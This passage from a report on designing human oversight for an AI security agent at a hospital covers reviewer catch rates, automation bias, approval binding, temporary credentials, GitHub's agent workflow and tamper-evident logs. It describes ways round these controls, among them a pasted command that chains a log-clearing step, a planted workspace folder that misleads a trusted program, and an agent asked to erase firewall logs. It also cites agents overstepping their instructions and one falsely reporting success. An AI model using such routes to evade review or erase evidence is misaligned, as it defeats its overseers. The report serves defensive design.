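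Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system gets feedback on the AI's accuracy only from the cases that a person checks. If early results make the AI look more accurate than it is, the system sends fewer cases for review and may never correct the mistake. Their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until it has enough reviews to justify a higher one. Dayos has a simpler safeguard, in which a reviewer audits a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks. The hospital could do the same for MENU-01 and similar servers, which would add a few reviews a day.

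Reusing approvals also saves time. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, an approval to edit files lasts for a session and an approval to run a command lasts permanently for a project. CodeBuddy requires a new approval if a later command fits an approved pattern but looks suspicious, though this depends on the software detecting the problem. The hospital could safely reuse an approval to block an address that reappears an hour later, but not an approval to isolate IMG-02, because a different patient may be in theatre by then.

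IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change recommendations and how quickly they respond, since very low figures may mean they are approving without reading. The hospital needs an expected rejection rate to compare with the actual one. Under the assumptions above, reviewers would reject about 6 per cent of recommendations, and four out of five rejections would be mistakes. A rate of 1 per cent could mean reviewers have stopped checking, or that they have become better at recognising correct recommendations.

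### When nobody answers

The review formula leaves out the cost of waiting. If a correct recommendation loses $D$ in value while it waits for approval, the right-hand side of the formula increases by $(1-p)(1-f)D$. In the $50,000 example, review is no longer worthwhile once $D$ exceeds about $500. For an urgent action, finding a reviewer quickly can matter as much as finding a good one.

The hospital therefore needs a response deadline for each reviewer as well as an expiry time for the record. For the IMG-02 record, which the AI submits at 02:55, the workflow might run as follows:

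1. At 02:55 it pages the clinician on call for radiology.
2. At 03:00, if that clinician has not decided, it also pages the senior clinician on duty.
3. At 03:10 it telephones the on-call medical director and alerts the head of security.
4. At 03:25 the record expires and the workflow logs "no decision", which is different from a rejection.

Opening the message doesn't stop the timer, because a clinician may read it and then be called to a patient. Each backup must have at least as much authority over clinical servers as the previous person. Otherwise a decision that needs a clinician could go to a non-clinician just because they are awake. The workflow takes the names from the staff rota, so the AI can't influence who receives the record. If the evidence still holds at 03:25, the AI can submit a new record with current log entries.

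Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is for when the normal route has failed. NHIMG, which publishes advice on managing machine identities, says it should be logged, limited in time and tied to an explicit identity. At the hospital, the on-call network engineer could have an emergency account that can isolate any server without the gate's approval. Using it would require the engineer's own security key, alert the head of security at once, and give access for only 15 minutes. Someone else would review every use the next day.

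The AI must not be able to open this account or trigger it through a recommendation. Otherwise an intruder could use a false emergency to get around every checkpoint. Emergency access also has to work during the failures it exists for. If the engineer's login depends on a network that malware has disabled, the hospital needs a printed procedure for unplugging the server.

### Should silence count as a refusal?

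Unlike the January version, IMDA's May 2026 version advises denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Under this default, IMG-02 stays connected if no clinician replies.

When an AI recommends isolating a hospital server in response to an alarm, there is a good case for not treating a reviewer's silence as approval. Many such alarms are false, and isolating the server would cut off two operating theatres. If silence counted as approval, the recommendation would take effect when people were least able to correct it. An attacker who wanted to disrupt surgery could trigger a false alarm and jam the pagers. Reviewers might also reply more slowly if they knew the action would go ahead without them.

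But refusing by default can also harm people. IMG-02 was sending out about 1 GB a minute, so another 30 GB of patient data could leave the hospital between the alarm and the record's expiry. An intruder who wants to steal data can exploit this default by jamming the same pagers. The harm from such a refusal may also go unnoticed until morning.

The choice depends on how the harms compare. Let $q$ be the chance that the server really is compromised, $H$ the harm that isolation would then prevent, and $O$ the harm from losing the scans. Surgeons lose the scans whether or not the alarm is true, so isolation is better than waiting only if

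$$qH > O$$

With $q$ at 0.63, the theft would have to be about 1.6 times as harmful as the outage. That could be true when nobody is operating. With two theatres in use, the outage could kill someone, so refusing is the better default.

The hospital also has an option less drastic than isolating the server, because Rule 5 allows it to block most outside addresses without asking anyone. If the AI submits `block_address` along with its request to isolate IMG-02, the block can stop the transfer within seconds while the clinicians keep access to their scans. The intruder may switch to another address, but that takes effort and gives the analyst another warning. The hospital can then keep treating silence as a refusal to isolate the server, with much less harm if nobody answers.

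Blocking an address won't help if malicious software is spreading from one imaging server to the next. Clinicians and security staff could then rely on a narrow rule they had agreed on in advance. For example, the rule might allow the gate to isolate an infected imaging server if the verifier has confirmed the spread on two others and the theatre schedule shows no operation in progress. People still make this decision, but they make it when they have time to argue about it. The rule also requires evidence that the attack is spreading, so an intruder can't satisfy it just by keeping a clinician away from the phone.

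## How well people catch wrong recommendations

Suppose the clinician on call for radiology answers the page at 03:00, and this time the AI is wrong. The 41 GB was a backup, and isolating IMG-02 would needlessly cut off two operating theatres. The verifier and the policy gate have already passed the record, so the outcome depends on whether the clinician notices the mistake.

The hospital's cost calculation assumed that reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong recommendations. The main reason to doubt that rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

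### Experiments with planted errors

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which recommendations are wrong, so researchers usually plant the errors themselves. Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate model output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

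Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

Those averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the group with flawed advice averaged about 62 per cent on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

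Experience helps people catch wrong recommendations, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

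| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required applying the reporting rules to recognise. At the hospital, an analyst would probably notice a wrong inventory number on the IMG-02 record, but may be less likely to recognise that a 41 GB transfer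 at that hour looks like a backup, because that is more like applying the reporting rules.

Some studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and those of the nine that did the same found a much weaker effect. Many of the rest relied on online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were evidently not copying the assessment, but this comparison doesn't measure how often physicians catch errors.

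The hospital can't take its own catch rate from any of these studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. A clinician deciding at 03:00 whether to disconnect a server has more at stake than an online worker, but less time and less knowledge of network logs.

A reviewer may be useful when they are better at the task than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. The losses were in making decisions, while creating content showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended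 to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Confirmation bias* (2025) by reanalysing an earlier experiment in which people helped by an AI had done better than both the AI alone and unaided people. Part of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more. At the hospital some of it should last, because the clinician can find out whether an operation is under way and the AI can't.

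### What approval and override rates leave out

Organisations usually know how often people approve recommendations, but they rarely know what share of the wrong ones people catch. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

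Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Suppose two reviewers at the hospital each get 400 recommendations, of which eight are wrong, and both approve 98 per cent. One rejects all eight wrong recommendations, while the other rejects eight at random and catches 0.16 errors on average.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, and treats this as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That may be right, but users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, which is much less likely with a single command.

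Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers were checking permission requests. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

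Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with that checker, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People protecting their own files might do better. Even so, the commands were obvious, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if approving had become a habit.

Hospitals have the opposite problem with drug-safety alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows a warning that the doctor can override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8 per cent of these warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and got 90 per cent. A common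 explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many unimportant warnings stop paying attention to any of them.

But a doctor who overrides a pointless warning has made the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or physicians recheck the overrides against guidelines. In one study, doctors overrode 77.4 per cent of drug-allergy warnings and 78.0 per cent of warnings about patients' kidney function. On rechecking, 92 per cent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides.

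Even an inappropriate override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may override an alert but later act on it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering an ECG. The software still records these cases as overrides.

The same was true of AI advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with known right answers. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, but the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. Changing how the advice appeared on screen changed how often people followed correct advice, but did not make them detectably better at overriding wrong advice.

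### What the catch rate does to the result

At the hospital, about eight of the 400 daily recommendations are wrong. The table shows how many of those errors get through if people review all 400. It also shows the average gain per review in the hospital's high-loss case, where a wrong action costs $50,000.

| Catch rate | Basis | Errors that get through each day | Average gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|
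| 60% | The hospital's assumption | 3.2 | $462 |
| 20% | A weaker reviewer | 6.4 | $62 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, overall | 6.9 | −$2 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 requests | 7.6 | −$88 |

The break-even catch rate of about 14 per cent assumes that the reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of correct recommendations. A reviewer who approves almost everything might reject only 1 per cent of them, which lowers the break-even rate to about 6 per cent. An inattentive reviewer can therefore be worth a little money while catching very few wrong recommendations.

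A weak review can also do harm not shown in the table. If managers believe that a person catches most errors, they may spend less on the verifier or let the AI propose riskier actions.

### When the AI argues its case

In most of these experiments the AI gave advice without trying to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI that was trying to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48 per cent ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

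The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

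This result applies only partly to someone reading the IMG-02 record. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the questions were about policy, so no one could settle them by checking a log. The participants also had no duty to check anything. A reviewer at the hospital reads a short form about a factual question, and a separate program has already looked up the evidence the form cites.

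The effect of volume is the part most likely to carry over to the hospital. If the AI could attach three pages of reasoning, a tired clinician would face dozens of claims with no time to test them, and the false ones might be as convincing as the true ones. The hospital should therefore limit the length of free text in the record and mark the claims that the verifier has confirmed.

A chat window would bring the hospital much closer to the conditions of the experiment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's brands deserved investment. When they questioned its answer, it produced more statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may concede more readily.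 Walsh doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer. Still, the researchers' advice to check claims outside the chat is sensible, so the clinician should ring the theatre and the analyst should open the backup schedule.

Anthropic took a stricter approach with its automated checker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes the agent's own messages from what the checker sees so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. Including those messages and the results from the agent's tools made the checker worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. It is unknown whether hiding the AI's reasoning would also help human reviewers, and they would lose a useful list of claims to check. The hospital could therefore show the action and the evidence first and reveal the reasoning on request.

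### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Neither training nor money has done much to solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had trouble despite having just completed 20 hours of training. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus might have worked, but money can't help people notice an error that they don't know how to recognise.

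Making rejection easier is more promising. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer, but the hospital cares more about missed errors. If it wants written reasons for high-risk decisions, it should require them for approvals as well as rejections, so that approving is never quicker.

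#### Recording one's own judgement first

An analyst could look at the log entries for IMG-02 and write "theft", "backup" or "can't tell" before seeing what the AI recommends. This should make it harder to adopt the AI's answer without thinking, but there is little evidence that it does. In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 online participants estimated the probability of each answer to a difficult question, then consulted GPT-4 and estimated again. Everyone gave a first estimate, so the study can't show whether giving one helped.

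The stronger argument for this remedy is that it makes reliance measurable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person who agrees with an AI may already have held the same view. If analysts record their own answer before seeing the AI's, the hospital can count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Recording that answer takes time, though, so the remedy suits the analyst's routine work better than an urgent page to a clinician.

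Recchia and colleagues also found that reading arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Presenting both sides could still be worthwhile for IMG-02, because a wrong isolation does far more harm than a mistaken rejection. The record could include the best innocent explanation for the transfer and the log entry that would confirm it.

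Having reviewers do their own research is not a reliable substitute. In the second study, participants saw the AI's answers, searched the web to check them, and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

#### A warning from other models

The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. Three models from other families rated the accuracy of the advice, and the light showed their average rating. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per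 cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which of the two additions helped. The result may also be too favourable because people wrote the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. Models often do share errors that arise naturally, and a green light on a shared error could make a reviewer less careful than no light at all.

An automated checker that can block an action by itself has similar limits. Anthropic's checker did far better than its testers on obviously dangerous commands, but an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

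#### Planted tests and rechecks

The hospital could measure its own catch rate as the researchers did, by mixing four false recommendations in with the 400 real ones each day. After 25 days it would have 100 results. If reviewers caught 60 of the false recommendations, the true catch rate for that kind of error would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent.

The test errors have to resemble the ones the AI really makes. A test full of wrong inventory numbers would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes, just as swapped digits made the workers in Beck and colleagues' study look competent. The best source is the AI's own past mistakes, with the names and times changed. The workflow must also keep approved test records away from the executor. It should hide which records are tests, stop sending them when real alarms are waiting, and never page a clinician in the middle of the night for one.

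These tests measure attention and may also improve it, since reviewers who know that some records are false have a reason to keep looking. None of the trials described here tested whether attention improves.

Rechecking a sample of approved recommendations catches kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Rechecking revealed the difference between the allergy and kidney overrides, and in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the recheckers agreed closely with one another. The person who rechecks should not see the first reviewer's verdict.

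Rechecking approvals is a slow way to measure the catch rate because missed errors are rare. By rechecking 20 approvals a day, the hospital would find about five missed errors a month if approvers catch 60 per cent of wrong recommendations, and about ten if they catch 20 per cent. Chance could account for much of that difference, so the hospital would need several months to tell the two rates apart, longer than it would need with planted tests.

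#### Rotation and second reviewers

The decline among Anthropic's testers, from 17 to 5 per cent, is a reason to limit how long anyone reviews without a break, but it doesn't show whether rotating reviewers helps. The hospital can't apply the number 50 directly, because a permission request can take seconds to answer, while 50 of the hospital's six-minute reviews would take five hours. The hospital could compare reviewers' results on planted tests early and late in a shift, and set the limit where they start to fall.

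Two reviewers together catch fewer errors than their individual rates suggest, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If each reviewer caught 60 per cent of errors independently, the two would catch 84 per cent. Suppose instead that half of the wrong recommendations contain slips that a reviewer catches 82 per cent of the time, and half break a rule in a way that a reviewer catches 31 per cent of the time, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment. One reviewer then catches 56.5 per cent overall. Two who never confer catch 97 per cent of the slips but only 52 per cent of the broken rules, or about 75 per cent overall.

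The real figure may be lower still, because both people have read the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality for this reason. A second reviewer also doubles the review time, and if either reviewer can reject a recommendation, the share of correct ones rejected rises from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. The hospital benefits more from pairing an analyst with a clinician, because they know different things.

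### When the law treats advice as the decision

A reviewer who approves everything can also change an organisation's legal position. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might expect to avoid this rule by limiting its software to recommendations.

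The EU's Court of Justice closed off much of that route in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a person a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. But the referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would lose protection, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

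Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act permits more automated decisions than the earlier law did, but organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

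Isolating IMG-02 is not a decision about a person, so neither rule is likely to apply to it. That would change if the hospital asked the AI to look for staff who open patients' records without a reason, and the AI recommended suspending a nurse. If the manager suspends everyone the AI names, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that an EU court could treat the recommendation as the decision. In the UK, the hospital would have to show that the manager's involvement was meaningful, and it could not show this with a log full of approvals.

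*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Article 22 alongside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, and sets out conditions for making that oversight real. Reviewers must know they may overrule the system, and their training should include cases where it is known to be wrong. They need to see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overruling it must not damage their careers, for instance by lowering the number of cases they clear. In the nurse's case, the manager would also need the access logs, the nurse's explanation and enough time to consider both. Neither law sets a minimum catch rate, but results from planted tests would be better evidence of meaningful involvement than the manager's signature.

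## Carrying out the authorised action and recording it

Suppose the alarm about IMG-02 is genuine after all, and at 03:05 the clinician approves isolating the server. IMG-02 is still connected at that moment, because an approval only permits the executor to act. The executor here is the isolation script, and it has six things to do:

1. Check that the approval is genuine, unused and still valid.
2. Obtain temporary credentials for the network switch that connects IMG-02.
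3. Confirm that the conditions behind the approval still hold.
4. Isolate the server.
5. Check that the isolation worked and had the expected effect.
6. Close the record and give up the credentials.

The AI takes no part in these steps and never holds the credentials. It is a "Reader" in the six agencies' terms, and the script is an "Actuator".

### The gap between checking and acting

Some time passes between a decision and the action it permits. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Things can go wrong even if the gap lasts only seconds. Someone with access to the queue could change the target from IMG-02 to IMG-03, a technician could give the name IMG-02 to a replacement machine, or a surgeon could open a scan. A faulty queue could also deliver the same approved record again the next day, after staff have cleaned the server and reconnected it.

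The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a fictional example in which a customer support agent has its permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent relies on. Because the original permission is still in effect, the attacker can access account functions that should have required a new check.

To prevent this, the hospital's policy gate turns the clinician's decision into an approval for one exact action:

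```
Approval      7316, for one use
Action        isolate_server
Target        IMG-02, inventory number 4471
Record        fingerprint 9f3c...a27e
Conditions    no approved transfer is under way
              no theatre has a scan open on IMG-02
Valid         03:05 to 03:25
Approved by   radiology clinician on call
Signature     policy gate
```

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value computed from the whole recommendation record. If anyone alters even one character of the record, the hash no longer matches and the script will not run. The signature prevents anyone without the gate's secret key from forging an approval. The inventory number guards against a reused name.

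To make the approval single-use, the script has to mark it as used in one indivisible step before acting, so that two copies of the script can't both go ahead. If the script crashes just after marking it, the approval is used up but IMG-02 is still connected. On restarting, the script should query the switch to check whether the isolation happened and, if it didn't, request a new approval. Marking the approval afterwards would risk performing the action twice, which is harmless when isolating a server but expensive when sending a payment.

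Binding and single use don't help when the surgeon opens a scan, because that doesn't change the record. Only a fresh check of the conditions can catch it, and a second or so still passes between the check and the command. Some systems can close this gap by checking and acting in a single operation, as when a database changes a value only if nobody else has changed it first. A network switch can't check which scans are open, so the hospital has to accept the delay and look for harm immediately after the command.

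### Payments, OAuth and saved plans

European banks already bind each approval to a specific action. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), approving an online payment generates an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. The bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the details on the customer's screen from tampering. Otherwise, malicious software could display a €50 payment to a plumber while requesting a code for €5,000 to a stranger.

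For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. Read literally, this would let someone change a €1,000 batch for two payees from €500 each to €900 and €100 without invalidating the code. If the hospital approves several isolations together, the approval should list the action for each server.

A bound code does not protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay the wrong account. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the EU's planned replacement rules would address some of these cases by extending checks of the payee's name to all credit transfers and requiring banks to refund consumers deceived by someone impersonating their bank. Similarly, tying approval 7316 to one server would not prevent that server from being isolated because of a false alarm.

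OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere, originally described permissions in broad terms such as "read this profile". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a structured field for precise permissions, such as a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A at a particular account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and attaches them to the token it issues, and the payment service enforces them. The server must refuse a request that contains a field it doesn't recognise, so nobody can add a term that the user never sees.

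A user can grant a different permission from the one the program requested, for instance by choosing a different account. Similarly, when a reviewer at the hospital edits a recommendation, the hospital's script must follow the approved version rather than the AI's original. The OAuth extension doesn't make tokens single-use, so a payment service that needs single-use tokens must record which ones it has already accepted.

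Terraform, a program that sets up servers and networks from written configuration files, comes closer to the hospital's case. An engineer can save a plan that lists every change Terraform would make, and a colleague can review it. Terraform then applies that plan instead of making a new one. If someone has made other changes through Terraform in the meantime, it rejects the plan as stale. Applying a plan that changes anything also makes that plan stale, so it can't run twice. However, Terraform compares the plan with its own record of the infrastructure, which doesn't show changes an engineer has since made to a server by hand, so the plan may go ahead on a false assumption. The hospital's script should therefore query the switch and the imaging system directly.

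### Approving outside the AI's reach

If the clinician approved by replying to the AI in a chat window, the AI would be reporting its own authorisation. An out-of-band approval travels over a separate channel that the AI can't read or write to, such as an app on the clinician's phone.

IBM describes a commercial version built with the identity company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. When an AI agent proposes a high-risk action, an identity service sends a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" directly to the person responsible, who confirms by tapping a physical key. The OAuth extension can carry the details of such a request. IBM presents this as proof that a specific person authorised the action but gives no results from using the system.

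A tap shows that someone with the key was present, but not that they read the message. Most of these keys have no screen, so the person relies on a phone or laptop to display the request accurately. The hospital's app should build its message from the action and target fields of the record that the gate will sign, and leave out any AI-written summary.

### Credentials that last two minutes

Anyone who took over an executor with a permanent administrator password could isolate any machine at any time. The six agencies recommend issuing credentials only when a high-impact action needs them and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

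At the hospital, the script presents approval 7316 to a separate credential service. The service checks the signature and returns a login that works on one switch for two minutes. Many switches can't restrict a login to a single connection, so the login might still let the script cut off other machines. The hospital can prevent this by putting a small program in front of the switch. The program holds the login instead of the script and accepts only `isolate_server` and `restore_connection`, for the machine named in the approval.

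The credential service now has more power than the script, because it can issue a login for any switch. The firewall must therefore block the AI's machine from reaching the service.

### A working design: GitHub's safe outputs

In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on chores such as sorting bug reports and updating documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, so they gave it no secrets and made it submit every change for checking.

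A typical run has three jobs. In the first, the agent reads the repository with a read-only token. To report a bug, it calls the `create_issue` tool. A gateway checks the request's format and adds the request to a file, but nothing changes on GitHub yet.

In the second job, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, another AI checks the requests and any proposed code for leaked passwords or malicious changes, and returns a pass or fail. It has no write access. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent with different instructions, so the two may miss the same threats. Workflow authors can add conventional security scanners to this job.

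The third job has write permission limited to what its task needs, so a job that creates issues can't change code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), whose October version is still a working draft, requires this job to check the format and number of requests, clean the text and confirm the target repository before it contacts GitHub. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists default limits per run of one new issue, one pull request (a proposed code change) and three added labels. If a batch exceeds the limit, the whole batch is rejected, so an agent that requests 500 issues gets none.

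The specification also limits the agent's choice of target. By default, a comment goes to the item that started the workflow, and the agent can pick another only if the author has allowed it. Before the last stage writes a failure report into an existing issue, it fetches that issue again to confirm that it is in the right repository and still open. The hospital's script makes the same recheck before isolating IMG-02.

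The specification describes how an agent without write access could still mislead a program that has it. The agent can create folders in its workspace, and a trusted program holding a GitHub token later searches the workspace for the code it should upload. An attacker could have the agent plant a folder labelled as a different repository, making the trusted program a confused deputy. GitHub's main defence is to consult a list of folders fixed before the agent starts. According to the specification, a planted folder can still mislead the search if the correct folder isn't on the list.

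GitHub has separated the credentials without requiring a person to approve each write. The specification says that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation, although workflow authors can use a preview mode that changes nothing. Skipping approval is reasonable for a bug report, which anyone can close. For code changes, however, Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported at the launch that an agent's pull requests always needed human approval before merging. For IMG-02, the hospital could copy GitHub's three jobs but would have to add the clinician between the second and third.

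### When a person pastes the AI's command

Many organisations have no isolation script. Instead, the AI writes a command and an engineer copies it into a terminal. The access rights are formally separate because only the engineer can log in to the switch. But the engineer may contribute nothing except the login, and would then be the confused deputy.

The AI might propose this command, in simplified form:

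```
isolate IMG-02 ; clear-log
```

The semicolon starts a second command, which erases the switch's log. A tired engineer who has just agreed to isolate IMG-02 could easily miss it. Pasted text can also contain a hidden line break that runs the command before the engineer finishes reading, or a letter from another alphabet that looks like an ordinary one. GitHub removes control characters and normalises look-alike letters in text from users before its agent reads it, and the hospital could apply the same filter to its AI's output.

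Retyping the command removes hidden characters, but it introduces typing errors such as IMG-20 for IMG-02. It also doesn't make the engineer think about whether the command is right.

It is better for the engineer to choose the action and target from a form that builds the command from the hospital's own template and rejects anything that doesn't match the approval. If no template exists, the engineer should write down what the command will change before running it, and ask a colleague if any part is unclear. The engineer should also use a temporary login limited to the one switch, because a pasted command can use every right the engineer's session has.

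### What the log must hold

Months later, an investigator may need to know why IMG-02 went offline. The words "isolated by svc-netops at 03:09" would identify only the script's account. The hospital needs an entry from every stage to reconstruct the decision.

| Stage | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The AI's account, the model version and the full recommendation record |
| Verification | The log entries that the verifier fetched, and the dry-run result |
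| Rules | The version of the rules, the facts the gate used and its verdict |
| Approval | Who decided, how they proved their identity, what the screen showed and when they answered |
| Execution | Who or what acted, the approval number, the result of the condition checks and the exact command |
| Result | The switch's reply, a separate measurement of the effect and any attempt to undo the action |

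The log should identify the temporary login by a number and never contain the password. If the same engineer approves and performs an action, both entries should name that engineer so an auditor can see that no second person took part.

The recorded result must come from the executor or another sensor. In GitHub's design, the agent receives "success" as soon as the gateway has recorded its request, even though a later job may reject it. The agent could then mistakenly report that it had created an issue.

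The AI must not be able to edit the log. Otherwise, an intruder who can plant instructions in the text it reads could have it delete the evidence. The six agencies describe an agent with broad access that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. They recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries before it is carried out. The hospital's AI can add to the recommendation queue, but a separate program copies each record from the queue into the log.

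Administrators can tamper with logs too. One common defence is to chain the entries together:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $H$ is a hash function, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $h_{n-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the hospital should send the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes. Checking the chain won't reveal an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false when a program wrote it. To find these, the investigator must compare logs from different places, such as the switch's own record and the firewall's traffic count. GitHub keeps separate logs at its firewall, its model connection and its tool gateway, which can be compared in the same way.

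### Undoing an action

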